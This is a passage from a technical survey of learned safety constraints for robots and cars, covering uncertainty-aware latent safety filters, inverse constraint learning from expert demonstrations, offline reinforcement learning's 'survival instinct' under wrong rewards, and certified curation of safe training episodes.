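The remaining weak point is the transition model. In an example from Seo and colleagues, the recordings of a simulated car never show it entering one of the two failure regions. When they simulated a drive into that region, the world model predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place. Because the recursion looks for the best action, it will favour any action that the model wrongly predicts will lead to safety.

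Their remedy is to count unfamiliar predictions as failures. Five or ten small networks learn to predict the next code, each with an estimate of its own random error. A score u measures how much the networks disagree beyond that random error. The margin becomes

min( ℓ(z), k(ε − u) ),

where k is a positive constant, so any step with u above the threshold ε is a failure. The recursion then also marks states from which the robot cannot avoid such steps. It matters that u depends on the action as well as the code. After an imaginary escape, the predicted code looks perfectly ordinary, and a version that checked only whether the code was familiar passed 44 per cent of the unsafe states, compared with 5 per cent for the full method.

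Conformal calibration here sets the threshold ε using ordinary recordings, since nobody has examples of what the data lack. In the simulated tasks, it guarantees with probability at least 95 per cent that a new recording of the same kind has at least 95 per cent of its steps below ε. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not how many unfamiliar steps also fall below the threshold.

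In the car experiment, the method raised balanced accuracy from 50 to 84 per cent when there were no recorded failures, but made no difference with 500 or more random recordings. The researchers used the car's true position to switch off the penalty outside the mapped area, which a designer with only images could not do. In a simulated task where an arm pulls the middle block from a stack of three, the failure rate over 1,000 starts was 41 per cent without a filter, 30 per cent with the original latent filter and 20 per cent with the new one. The share of runs that timed out rose from 1 to 8 per cent. On a real Jenga tower, the researchers replayed 50 recorded collapses through each filter. The tower fell in 82 per cent of replays with the original filter and 8 per cent with the new one.

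This is over-marking by an algorithm, and it can protect against a hazard the designer forgot, but only if the recordings lack that hazard too. If they contain many toppled vases labelled as safe, the networks' predictions of how a vase topples will agree, u will be low, and the filter will let the robot knock one over.

The networks' predictions can also be similar but wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch on which a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement score hardly changed, and the car crashed. Their filter compares each predicted code with the code of the image that arrives. It then searches the codes within a radius q of the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds. On the slippery patch the errors jumped, which increased q, and the fallback policy steered the car away in time.

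*Adaptive conformal inference* sets the radius q. The filter keeps a running tolerance α_t and chooses q so that a share α_t of past errors exceed it. With a target of 20 per cent and the paper's step size, α_t falls by 0.04 when an error exceeds the radius and rises by 0.01 when it doesn't, so the changes cancel if one error in five exceeds the radius. A cap calibrated on held-out recordings stops the search from reaching codes that don't correspond to anything real.

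Cao and Bansal tested this on a real arm that throws a tomato into a bin, in 480 replays across four filters. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the best alternative rescued half as many failing throws as their method. In a simulated task with a vase, treating unfamiliar states as failures gave the fewest failures once the world model was disturbed, but the robot often stalled. The adaptive filter completed more runs but had somewhat more failures.

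Their theorem bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. For a run of 150 steps (ten seconds) with the settings of the tomato experiment, it guarantees with probability at least 75 per cent that this happens in no more than about 56 per cent of steps. This is a weak bound on prediction errors, and it does not bound failures, because the value function was itself trained inside the faulty world model. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which Cao and Bansal note may no longer hold once the filter starts to intervene.

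Prediction errors can't reveal what the encoder leaves out, either. In the cart-and-pole example, the predicted and observed codes would match exactly while the cart ran off its track, and the radius would shrink.

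## No specification: inferring the unsafe set from expert behaviour

A latent safety filter still needs people to decide which images show a failure, and this is difficult for failures like tailgating. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) write in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that specifying constraints by hand is slow and error-prone, and that many constraints hold whatever the task. For example, a kitchen robot should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

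People who can't state a rule for which states are unsafe can often still follow one. *Inverse constraint learning* takes recordings of experts doing their tasks safely, along with the reward they were pursuing, and infers what they were avoiding. The designer doesn't have to specify any unsafe states, but has to know the reward and be confident that the experts acted safely.

### What a detour reveals

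Suppose a warehouse robot should deliver parcels as fast as possible. The direct route takes 10 seconds, but a skilled operator always steers the robot along one that takes 14. If the direct route were allowed, the operator would be wasting four seconds on every delivery, so something along that route is presumably forbidden. This inference requires knowing the reward. Without it, the recordings would show where the operator went, but not that the operator had turned down a better route.

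Kim, Swamy and colleagues build their method on this presumption, as a game between a policy and a constraint. Let J(π, f) be the expected total of a function f along the trajectories of policy π, and let π_E be the expert's policy. The game repeats two steps:

- The policy π maximises its reward J(π, r) while keeping its cost J(π, c) under the current constraint c below a small limit.
- The new constraint c maximises J(π, c) − J(π_E, c), which puts a high cost on states that the policy visits and the expert doesn't.

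The first constraint forbids nothing, so the policy takes the direct route, and the second step then penalises that route. The policy switches to the next-best route, perhaps one that takes 11 seconds. If the operator never used that route either, the constraint comes to forbid it too. With a single task, this can go on until the constraint forbids everything the expert didn't do. Kim, Swamy and colleagues acknowledge the problem and use demonstrations of many tasks to limit it. An operator who also delivers to the far shelves has to cross other parts of the floor, which is evidence that those parts are allowed.

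### Why the inferred set contains the doomed states

Qadri and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the game finds the whole backward reachable tube, not just the failure set. They had already shown that an expert who avoids the failure set behaves exactly like one who avoids the tube, so no recording of the expert can be used to distinguish the two sets.

It assumes that the policy and the expert both maximise reward plus *entropy*, a bonus for randomness, so that each gives some probability to everything it may do. In the first round nothing restrains the policy, and it visits every state, including those inside trees. The expert visits every viable state but never enters the tube. The constraint is a classifier that separates the policy's states from the expert's, and the best possible classifier gives state s the score

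c(s) = log( ρ(s) / ρ_E(s) ),

where ρ(s) and ρ_E(s) measure how often the policy and the expert visit s. Inside the tube ρ_E is zero, so the score is infinite. Everywhere else it is finite. A single round therefore recovers the tube.

This approach relies mainly on the assumption that the expert visits every viable state. If that were true, one could find the tube by listing the states missing from the recordings, without knowing the reward. Real experts leave most viable states unvisited, and the game may err on the side of caution by marking those as unsafe. Qadri and colleagues note that combining many tasks makes the assumption easier to satisfy. Even then, the game would make the same cautious error with a clearing ringed by trees, unless some recording started inside it.

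They simulated a vehicle driving around a round obstacle while a disturbance pushed it at up to 0.6 units per second along each axis. An agile version can reverse at 0.9 units per second, fast enough to back away against the strongest combined push of about 0.85, while a sluggish version can reverse at only 0.1. They trained experts with access to the obstacle's location on about 200 start-goal pairs, then used only the demonstrations as input to the game. They compared the inferred sets with tubes computed on a grid of 8 million states.

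The inferred sets resembled the tubes for both vehicles, and Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the experts' coverage. For the agile vehicle, the tube is almost the same as the obstacle. They suggest that earlier researchers mistook the inferred set for the failure set because those researchers mostly tested agile systems.

### A constraint learned from better brakes

In the gentle-braking example, car A needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s and car B needs 25 m. An ideal method infers the 10 m limit from experts who use car A's full braking. If a designer applies that limit unchanged to car B, a state 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s counts as safe, although car B cannot stop in time from there. If car B starts braking only at the 10 m limit, it hits the wall at about 7.7 m/s.

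A hand-written failure set also applies to car B, because touching the wall is a failure for both cars. The designer only has to recompute the tube with car B's brakes.

One can repair the learned constraint in the same way, by treating car A's tube as a failure set and computing car B's tube around it. The result is exact, although Qadri and colleagues expect it to be too cautious when the new vehicle is less agile than a moderately agile original. From any state where car B can stay safe, it can remain among such states for ever, and none of them lies in car A's smaller tube. Avoiding car A's tube therefore does not restrict car B any further, and the calculation gives 25 m again. A constraint learned from car B is too cautious for car A, since it keeps car A 25 m away when 10 m would do.

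The inferred limit depends as much on the expert's habits as on the brakes, since recordings of gentle drivers in car A would also give a limit of 25 m.

Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set itself by learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. This would remove states that are doomed for only some vehicles. But if any one constraint omits a real failure state, the combined set omits it too.

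### Training a barrier function on inferred labels

Yang and Sibai, who gave the tailgating example, use the game to label states for a barrier function. They start with expert demonstrations, known dynamics and a *reference controller*, which does the task without regard for safety. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the reference controller in simulation from random starting states.
2. Label each visited state unsafe if the constraint function c scores it at δ or higher, and safe otherwise.
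3. Train a barrier function B on these labels, with the safe, unsafe and ascent terms described earlier.
4. Run the reference controller with B as its safety filter, and retrain c to output 1 on the states it visits and −1 on the expert's states.

The filtered controller takes the place of the policy, so no round needs a full reinforcement learning run.

The threshold δ determines what share of the samples near a state must come from the filtered controller, rather than the expert, for the state to count as unsafe. If that share is p, the squared-error loss is smallest at c = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. With δ = 0.6, a state counts as unsafe if at least 80 per cent of the samples near it come from the controller. With δ = 0.3, which Yang and Sibai used for one task, the minimum is 65 per cent.

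This method was compared with a barrier function trained on true viability labels and with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. The table gives percentages of runs.

| Task | Collisions, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Collisions, ROCBF | Success, inferred labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.6 | 86.2 |
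| Pendulum | 0.2 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Constant-speed car | 1.8 | 0.3 | 69.3 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 | 1.5 | 75.0 | 77.2 | 98.0 |

ROCBF's perfect safety with the point robot means little, because the robot reached its goal in only 9.8 per cent of runs. The second baseline, the in-distribution barrier, failed in 2.8 per cent of pendulum runs and 65.7 per cent of quadrotor runs.

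The quadrotor crashed more than ten times as often as it did with true labels, so Yang and Sibai's description of their results as comparable is fair only for the first three tasks. Part of the gap comes from a shortcut. In these runs, they trained B only in the last round. In earlier rounds, they searched a grid for the action closest to the reference controller's that did not violate c one step later. Without the shortcut, training took about a quarter longer and the quadrotor's collision rate fell to 9.3 per cent, still six times the rate with true labels.

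They judged the labels' accuracy on the pendulum by eye. The inferred labels were the closest to the true ones and correctly marked most of the doomed states, while ROCBF marked some states near the goal as unsafe. With the point robot, c also marked the area far from the obstacle, which had no demonstrations, as unsafe.

The filter's performance is highly sensitive to δ. Yang and Sibai recommend trying values between 0 and 1 and keeping the one that does best on validation data. But someone has to recognise failures to count them during validation, and a designer who can do that could have labelled them directly.

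The method also isn't offline, since it needs a simulator in which the reference controller can crash. Other recent methods need trial and error too. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns a barrier function while the robot practises. It treats all the expert's states as safe and all the learner's as unsafe. The paper calls this a simplifying assumption, and it becomes less accurate as the learner improves.

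### Learning from safe recordings alone

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the offline problem as inferring the constraint and learning the policy from a fixed dataset that includes the expert's trajectories. The rest of the dataset can be a problem because it may include unsafe behaviour. According to *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026), the main earlier method, ICSDICE, finds unsafe regions partly from recordings of policies that may have violated the constraint.

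Zhang and colleagues replace those recordings with simulated ones. They train a dynamics model on the expert's data, take 24-step stretches of that data and simulate 64 variants of each with random changes to the actions. They treat a variant as an example of forbidden behaviour if it has a higher total reward than the expert's actions, including an estimate of the reward after the 24 steps.

They prove that this is right if the expert is optimal and both the model and the estimate are exact. If a higher-reward variant satisfied the constraint throughout, the expert could have followed it and continued safely from where it ended, for a higher total reward. That would contradict the expert's optimality, so the variant must violate the constraint at some step. If no safe continuation exists, the exact estimate is minus infinity, so the variant is not selected.

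In practice, the estimate is based only on safe recordings, so it can't be used to identify states where failure is already unavoidable. A variant that ends with a car speeding toward a wall may get a high estimated reward and be classed as forbidden before the car hits anything. This departs from the proof, but it errs on the side of caution.

The variants don't determine where the boundary should lie, so Zhang and colleagues use the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions* to place it. These conditions describe how the reward and the constraints balance at an optimum. If a small change of action would have raised the reward and the expert didn't make it, a constraint must have prevented it. This part of the loss also keeps the expert's states on the allowed side of the boundary and close to it. The exact conditions link all the time steps and made training unstable, so Zhang and colleagues apply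 a simplified version to each step separately.

Neither part of the method works well alone. For an ant-like robot with a speed limit, 77 per cent of the steps in a mixed dataset were truly allowed. A constraint trained only on variants allowed none of the steps, one trained only on the optimality conditions allowed 99 per cent, and the full method allowed 68 per cent.

On five simulated robots, the resulting policies violated the constraint in 3 to 74 of every 1,000 steps, compared with 82 to 170 for ICSDICE. Their training data included violations before it was filtered using the inferred constraint, so the experiment doesn't cover a designer who has only safe recordings.

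The dynamics model is a weak point because, as with the log of gentle braking, it has to predict the effects of extreme actions from the expert's milder ones. Zhang and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 2 to actions limited to the range from −1 to 1, so more than 60 per cent of the action values end up at a limit. Between 92 and 100 per cent of the selected variants contained a real violation, but this check used the predicted states, so it doesn't show whether the robot could reach those states.

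A designer who knows the constraint's form needs less data. In one test, a robot had to stay to the right of a line at −3, and only the line's position was unknown. From a single trajectory, a related method placed the line at −2.98 for a cheetah-like robot. For the ant, it placed the line at −2.05, which wrongly ruled out almost a unit of permitted ground. ICSDICE used more data and placed the ant's line at −3.99, almost a unit inside the forbidden area.

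### What safe demonstrations can prove

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) identifies states that must be unsafe, assuming that the dynamics and costs are known and the demonstrations are optimal. Any lower-cost trajectory between the same endpoints as a demonstration must then contain at least one unsafe state, but it may not be clear which one. The paper therefore divides the space into cells and calls a cell *guaranteed unsafe* if it is unsafe in every assignment of safe and unsafe cells that fits the trajectories.

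This certainty provably covers only the outer shell of the unsafe set, which is no thicker than the distance the system can move in one time step. A trajectory that goes deeper must first pass through the shell, and a violation there would already explain why the expert avoided the trajectory. In continuous time, the shell shrinks to the boundary of the unsafe set.

A complete shell would keep the system out, because no single step could jump over it, but the shell can have gaps. In one example on a 5-by-5 grid, where the objective is to minimise path length, there are about 34 million possible unsafe sets. Four demonstrations reduce the number to 256, and the shorter trajectories reduce it to three. No further demonstration can separate those three, because no shorter path passes through only one of the two uncertain cells.

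The guaranteed cells are thus only part of the true unsafe set. A policy that avoids only those cells can still fail, so guaranteeing that it never fails requires treating the uncertain cells as unsafe too. The guaranteed cells also exclude states that are merely doomed, because the true failure set is one of the explanations that fit. These cells can therefore be reused for another vehicle, like a hand-written failure set, once someone computes that vehicle's tube.

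*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to certify policies as safe without knowing what the experts wanted. It assumes that each safety constraint limits the expected total of a weighted sum of known *features*, such as seconds spent speeding. Any policy whose expected feature totals are a weighted average of the experts' totals is then safe. For example, suppose one driver averages 4 seconds of speeding and 1 second of close following per trip, and another averages 0 and 3. A policy that averages 2 seconds of each satisfies every limit that both drivers satisfy.

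No larger set is certain to be safe, because for any policy outside this one, some constraint fits all the demonstrations but forbids that policy. The method can't even certify a driver who averages 1 for speeding and 1 for close following, because nobody has specified that these are bad.

A limit on average cost guarantees that failures never happen only when the cost counts failures and every demonstrator's expected cost is exactly zero. Any weighted average of those expected costs is then zero too. But recordings can't establish that an expected cost is exactly zero. In Lindner and colleagues' bound, a tolerance ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many recordings.

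They tested the method at a simulated road junction. Every policy it found inside the certified set was safe, and about 200 demonstrations were enough for good performance. When it found no such policy, the car stood still in front of the junction. The learned limits also kept the car safe among much more aggressive drivers, but the method had to find a new policy by trial and error in the simulator.

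### When experts have other reasons

Several constraints can fit the same expert behaviour, so a method has to choose among them. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) explain in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* that researchers usually look for the smallest constraint that accounts for the demonstrations. This is risky when the policy must never fail, because it treats every uncertain state as safe. The opposite approach, avoiding everything the experts didn't do, leads to very conservative policies. Their method is a compromise that discourages the policy from valuing an unfamiliar state above similar demonstrated ones, but it learns online.

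Demonstrations of more tasks help identify an unsafe state only if at least one task gives the experts a reason to enter it. For example, if no recorded trip would have been shorter through a flooded underpass, the recordings contain no evidence that the underpass is unsafe. A policy learned from them could then drive into it on the first new trip for which it is a short cut.

Experts can also be inefficient, which makes some safe behaviour look forbidden. Chou and colleagues allow for this if the inefficiency has a known limit. If the warehouse operator's 14-second route is at most 10 per cent slower than the best safe one, only routes that take less than 12.7 seconds are certainly unsafe. Lindner and colleagues' safety guarantee doesn't require efficient experts.

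Reckless experts are a more serious problem because all these methods assume the demonstrations are safe. If some drivers tailgate without crashing, tailgating looks acceptable unless someone marks those episodes as unsafe.

Finally, experts avoid things for reasons other than safety. A driver may take a detour to avoid a toll. If the designer's reward leaves out the toll, the method infers that the toll road is forbidden. This error only reduces performance, but overstating a non-safety reason in the reward is dangerous because the method can miss a real hazard. Suppose drivers avoid a mountain road because of ice, but the designer believes they are saving fuel and exaggerates the mountain road's fuel cost in the reward. The reward then fully explains the detour, so the method doesn't infer that the road is unsafe.

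Yang and Sibai point out that their method, too, would mark states as unsafe if the expert left the reference controller's path for a reason unrelated to safety. Their main tests don't measure how much harm this does. Zhang and colleagues tested an inexact reward by replacing the true one with a network trained to predict it. Violations rose on all five robots, from 15 to 89 per 1,000 steps on one and from 54 to 134 on another. They reduced this increase by training the network to match how the reward changes with each state and action, but that training used the exact reward.

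## Wrong labels and safe behaviour: when the dataset protects the policy

Inverse constraint learning needs the right reward, so a designer who exaggerates the fuel cost of an icy road can cause the method to miss a real hazard. Offline reinforcement learning sometimes works despite far worse errors in the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. Some standard algorithms still learned policies that did their task well and rarely fell over, although the data contained no safety labels.

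### A robot trained on reversed rewards

The clearest results come from Hopper, a one-legged robot that must move forward as fast as possible. An episode lasts 1,000 steps unless the robot falls. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" recordings from the many policies that preceded it in training, and "medium-expert" recordings from both medium and expert policies. The table gives scores for ATAC, an algorithm that judges each policy by a deliberately low value estimate that still roughly fits the data. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

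| Dataset | Recorded policy | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62 | 68 | 87 | 77 | 77 | 73 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |

On the medium Hopper data, ATAC did better with any of the wrong rewards than with the true one. With the wrong rewards, the robot stayed up for almost all of the 1,000 steps, compared with 808 under the true reward and 457 in the recordings. The true reward favours speed, which may make falls more likely.

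On the medium-replay data, the scores dropped, but the robot still seldom fell. With each wrong reward, PSPI, a similar algorithm, kept the robot upright for at least 996 steps on average, while its score fell from 101 to between 31 and 47. These varied recordings contain many ways of staying upright without getting far. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, however badly the robot moves. With the wrong rewards, ATAC scored well below the recorded average on the medium-expert HalfCheetah data and slightly above it on the other four HalfCheetah datasets, where it did about as well as imitation.

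The choice of algorithm matters too. With conservative Q-learning on the medium Walker2d data, the robot stayed up for 991 steps when trained with the true reward but only 87 to 322 with the wrong ones. In the recordings, it stayed up for 840. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) found a similar difference between algorithms in a pedestrian-crossing task with zero reward labels. Training with BPPO remained fast and stable, but conservative Q-learning and another method that computes each value from the next one were much more affected.

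### Two actions, one of which ends the recording

Li and colleagues attribute the effect to pessimism about missing data, which gives the policy what they call a *survival instinct*, a tendency to choose actions that keep it within the data for a long time. If the long recordings are mostly safe, a policy that stays within the data also behaves safely.

Suppose a robot can take a steady step or lunge. After a steady step it can carry on as before. After a lunge it falls and the recording stops. The designer has reversed the rewards, so a steady step earns −1 and a lunge earns +1. With γ = 0.99, taking steady steps for ever is worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. A lunge is worth

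1 + 0.99M,

where M is the value that the algorithm assigns to the state after the lunge, from which the data contain no further actions.

If M is 0, the lunge is worth 1, so the robot lunges and falls at once. A pessimistic algorithm makes M much lower. Li and colleagues' version of ATAC allows values down to −200. At that value the lunge is worth −197, so the robot keeps stepping. Steady stepping is worth more than the lunge whenever M is below about −102. If all rewards are zero, any negative M keeps the robot stepping.

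The experiments fit this difference. On all ten Hopper and Walker2d datasets, the best ATAC setting for the reversed reward was at least as pessimistic as the best one for the zero reward. Random rewards are an easier test than they look because they average 0.5, so steady steps are worth about 50 and beat the lunge even if M is 0. A reward that is always positive encourages the robot to stay up whenever a fall stops it from earning more, although Li and colleagues write that none of the wrong rewards does so.

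Low values also spread backward, so a state gets a low value if every recorded continuation from it soon ends in a fall. This resembles computing the backward reachable tube, with "no data" in place of the specified failure set. Imitation does not spread values backward, so it copies the lunge as often as it appears in the data.

Li and colleagues illustrate the contrast in a small grid world, where touching lava ended a recording early and an agent that reached a key could stay there for ever. They used pessimistic value iteration, which lowers each value estimate by a penalty that grows with its uncertainty (*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The agent trained this way reached the key with all three wrong rewards, while imitation failed.

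### What the data have to satisfy

Let r be the true reward, r̂ the wrong one in the dataset, and J(π, f), as before, the expected total of f under policy π. Let c(s, a) be 1 if the data never contain action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem:

maximise J(π, r̂), subject to J(π, c) = 0.

The policy collects as much of the wrong reward as it can without leaving the states and actions that the data covers. The proofs cover ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms, but not conservative Q-learning, and they assume finite sets of states and actions.

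The condition on the data is called *positive bias*. Let π\* be the best policy under the true reward. The data are 1/ε-positively biased for a class of wrong rewards if, for every r̂ in the class and every δ ≥ 0, each policy that comes within δ of solving the problem above satisfies

J(π\*, r) − J(π, r) ≤ ε + O(δ),

where O(δ) is at most a constant times δ. One way to meet the condition is through the length of the recordings. In a task of H steps, it is enough that every recording that lasts all H steps earns a true reward within ε of the best possible. The medium-replay data fail this test because some full-length recordings have low scores.

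For a task of H steps, the learned policy π̂ then satisfies two bounds with high probability:

J(π\*, r) − J(π̂, r) ≤ ε + O(ι),

P(π̂ visits a state outside the data) ≤ ι.

Here ι = δ + κ(δ) plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows, where κ(δ) is the most extra reward, under the wrong labels, that a policy could gain by violating the constraint by up to δ. A smaller δ gives a tighter bound but requires more pessimism. If transitions are deterministic and rewards lie between −1 and 1, a policy can gain at most 2H by leaving the data, so a penalty above 2H prevents it from leaving. If a high-reward action leaves the data only one time in a hundred, the penalty may have to be a hundred times larger.

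The second bound doesn't contain ε, so it doesn't require positive bias, and it holds for any wrong reward in the class. It does require that some policy can stay within the data. It also limits only the chance of leaving the data, so it limits the chance of failure only if the data contain no true failures. In that case, every true failure lies outside the data, and this is another instance of marking too much.

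### Someone still marked the failures

Li and colleagues deleted the fall from every Hopper and Walker2d recording before training on the wrong rewards. If they had kept it, the algorithms would have treated the fall as a permanent state inside the data, and a policy could have stayed within the data by falling. Although the rewards were wrong, the researchers still had to know correctly which states were failures.

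Deleting the falls also explains some of the results. On Hopper data recorded from a random policy, ATAC scored 6 with the true reward and 18 to 31 with the wrong ones. Deleting the falls raised its score with the true reward to 19. On the medium Walker2d data, deleting the falls hurt conservative Q-learning, cutting its time upright from 991 to 130 steps even with the true reward. Its short runs with wrong rewards are therefore weak evidence about the effect of those rewards.

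In 15 robot-arm tasks, Li and colleagues marked successes instead. The original recordings all last 500 steps whether or not the arm succeeds, so their length does not indicate success. The researchers ended each episode at success and treated the goal as a state where the robot could stay for ever. Trained with the wrong rewards, ATAC then inserted a peg in 83 to 92 per cent of trials, compared with 58 per cent for imitation. Leaving out such a marker could be dangerous in a hospital. If a record stops when a patient recovers and goes home, recovery looks like missing data, and a pessimistic algorithm may favour treatments that keep patients in intensive care.

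Li and colleagues tested safety more directly on 16 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They deleted every recorded step with a non-zero cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest, using the true reward. The limit was a total cost of about 34 per episode. ATAC met it on nine tasks and PSPI on six. The best specialised method for each task, trained on the full data with cost labels, met it on seven. On the four tasks where the robot must move in a circle, ATAC's cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit.

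Li and colleagues call offline reinforcement learning "intrinsically safe" when the data are safe, but ATAC's cost averaged about 36 per episode even on the other 12 tasks. This is probably partly because the theory separates recorded states sharply from unrecorded ones, while a neural network blurs that boundary by generalising from one state to its neighbours. FISOR later failed on all 17 of Xue and colleagues' tasks without unsafe data, which is a stronger warning because FISOR also keeps its policy close to the recorded actions.

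Other methods also depend on correct labels when they remove unsafe data. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discards every recording whose total cost exceeds the limit, so a hazard without a cost label stays in the training data. Filtering can also remove information that an algorithm needs. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) learns from people's comparisons of recorded segments, and it no longer learned safe behaviour when it dropped the pairs in which the preferred segment or both segments were unsafe. This result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' theorem, because the method learns from preferences, but it rules out safe data as a general remedy.

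### Pessimism preserves bad habits too

A crash usually ends a recording, but tailgating and speeding don't. Long recordings can therefore contain a lot of both, and a policy that stays within the data may copy them.

Correcting the reward may not help. Li and colleagues warn that offline reinforcement learning can preserve racial and other social biases in the data, and that relabelling the data with a different reward does not easily remove them. Similarly, if every recorded driver tailgated, the data contain no examples of keeping a safe distance, and a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will avoid keeping one however high the designer sets the penalty for tailgating.

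With more varied data, a policy trained on a corrected reward could choose from more behaviours, but one trained on a wrong reward could also do more harm. Choosing the data is difficult for the designer because FISOR and the latent safety filters work better when the recordings include failures, whereas the protection described here depends on failures being absent.

A similar limit applies in research on *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high score in ways the designer did not want. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method that keeps the new policy close to a reference policy and guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, provided that the wrong reward is positively correlated with the true one under the reference policy. The guarantee therefore does not cover a reversed reward, which has a correlation of −1,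 or a zero reward, which has no correlation.

Closeness to a safe policy also can't always separate improvements from hacks. Suppose the safe policy scores 10 on the observed reward, a genuine improvement scores 12 at a distance of 1 from it, and a hack scores 20 at a distance of 2. If the designer subtracts λ times the distance from each score, the improvement beats the safe policy only when λ is below 2 and beats the hack only when λ is above 8, so no single λ makes it beat both. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for a suitable λ in four small grid worlds and found that in many cases none existed.

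### The log doesn't reveal whether it is protective

Li and colleagues propose a measure of positive bias. One trains an algorithm on the zero, random and reversed rewards, scores the three policies by the true reward, and takes the worst score, J_min. With J\* as the best achievable score, the estimate is

J\* / (J\* − J_min),

or infinity if J_min is at least J\*. With J\* = 100, ATAC's results give about 12 for the medium Hopper data, 1.9 for medium-replay and 1.7 for the medium-expert HalfCheetah data. But computing J_min requires the true reward and somewhere to try the policies out. A designer with only a log and a doubtful specification has neither.

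The published scores depend on the same knowledge. For algorithms with an adjustable degree of pessimism, Li and colleagues chose the setting that gave the best true score in trial runs, separately for each robot dataset and wrong reward. They used three trial runs for the robot arm and two for the other robots. Even choosing by true score could mislead. In one case, PSPI kept Hopper up for an average of 925 steps in the trial runs but only 546 in the ten final runs.

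We can't tell from the log alone whether the behaviour it records is safe, just as we couldn't tell from the log of gentle braking how well the brakes worked. Identical recordings of drivers crossing a bridge could come from a town where the bridge is sound or from one where it is close to collapse, and a pessimistic policy would cross it in either town.

Li and colleagues recommend testing offline algorithms with wrong rewards as well as the true one, because a high score may come from the data instead of the reward. Staying within the data can also be useful. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses pessimism to keep a learner near expert recordings. In its example, the expert always turns left in a branching tree. Pessimism makes every right turn look bad, so the learner can copy the expert without exploring the other branches, which number about a million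 in a tree 20 levels deep. Li and colleagues suggest choosing the data so that staying within them leads to the desired behaviour, and *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) applies this idea to safety by using a calibrated filter on the training data.

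## Labels on whole episodes: certifying the training data

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming show how to select safe training episodes when the designer can't write a cost function. The designer only needs to say which of two short clips looks safer and whether a whole episode exceeded a total cost budget. The method uses 200 of these episode judgements to compute a statistical guarantee about the chosen episodes.

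The budget limits harm rather than forbidding every failure, so with a budget of 25, an episode with a total cost of 24 counts as safe.

### From comparing clips to choosing episodes

The method starts with 1,000 pairs of 30-step clips and a label for the safer clip in each pair. A network gives every state a score, and training fits the rule

P(the first clip is safer) = 1 / (1 + exp(B − A)),

where A and B are the sums of the scores over the first and second clips. If A is 2 higher than B, the probability is 88 per cent.

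The comparisons constrain only these sums. If two states always appear in the same clips, raising one score and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the sums unchanged, so the score of a single state may mean little. Haroon and Fleming therefore average the scores over each episode, keep those episodes above a threshold and train a policy to imitate them.

### Testing a selection with 200 labels

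They set the threshold with Learn-then-Test, a general statistical method. The designer draws 200 episodes at random from the log and labels each as within or over budget. The procedure first tests the top-scoring 15 per cent of the log, then the top 20 per cent, and so on up to 70 per cent. It stops at the first failure and certifies the last selection that passed.

For example, suppose the log has 2,000 episodes. The top 15 per cent is 300 episodes, and about 30 of the 200 labelled ones will be among them. If the designer accepts an unsafe share of at most α = 0.25, the selection breaks the limit when it contains 76 or more unsafe episodes. Suppose 4 of the 30 labelled episodes are unsafe. If the selection contained exactly 76 unsafe episodes, the chance of finding 4 or fewer in the sample would be

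p = Σ C(76, k) × C(224, 30 − k) / C(300, 30), summed over k = 0 to 4, ≈ 0.080,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With more than 76, the chance would be even lower. The selection passes because p is below the permitted error rate, δ = 0.1. With 5 unsafe episodes in the sample, p would be 0.177 and the selection would fail.

The guarantee is that, over the random draw of the 200 episodes,

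P(the procedure certifies a selection whose unsafe share exceeds α) ≤ δ.

The guarantee holds for the whole sequence of tests because the procedure can certify a bad selection only if the first bad one it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. The proof holds even if the scores are poor. But the episodes to be labeled must be drawn at random, so a designer who labels only those that look interesting loses the guarantee.

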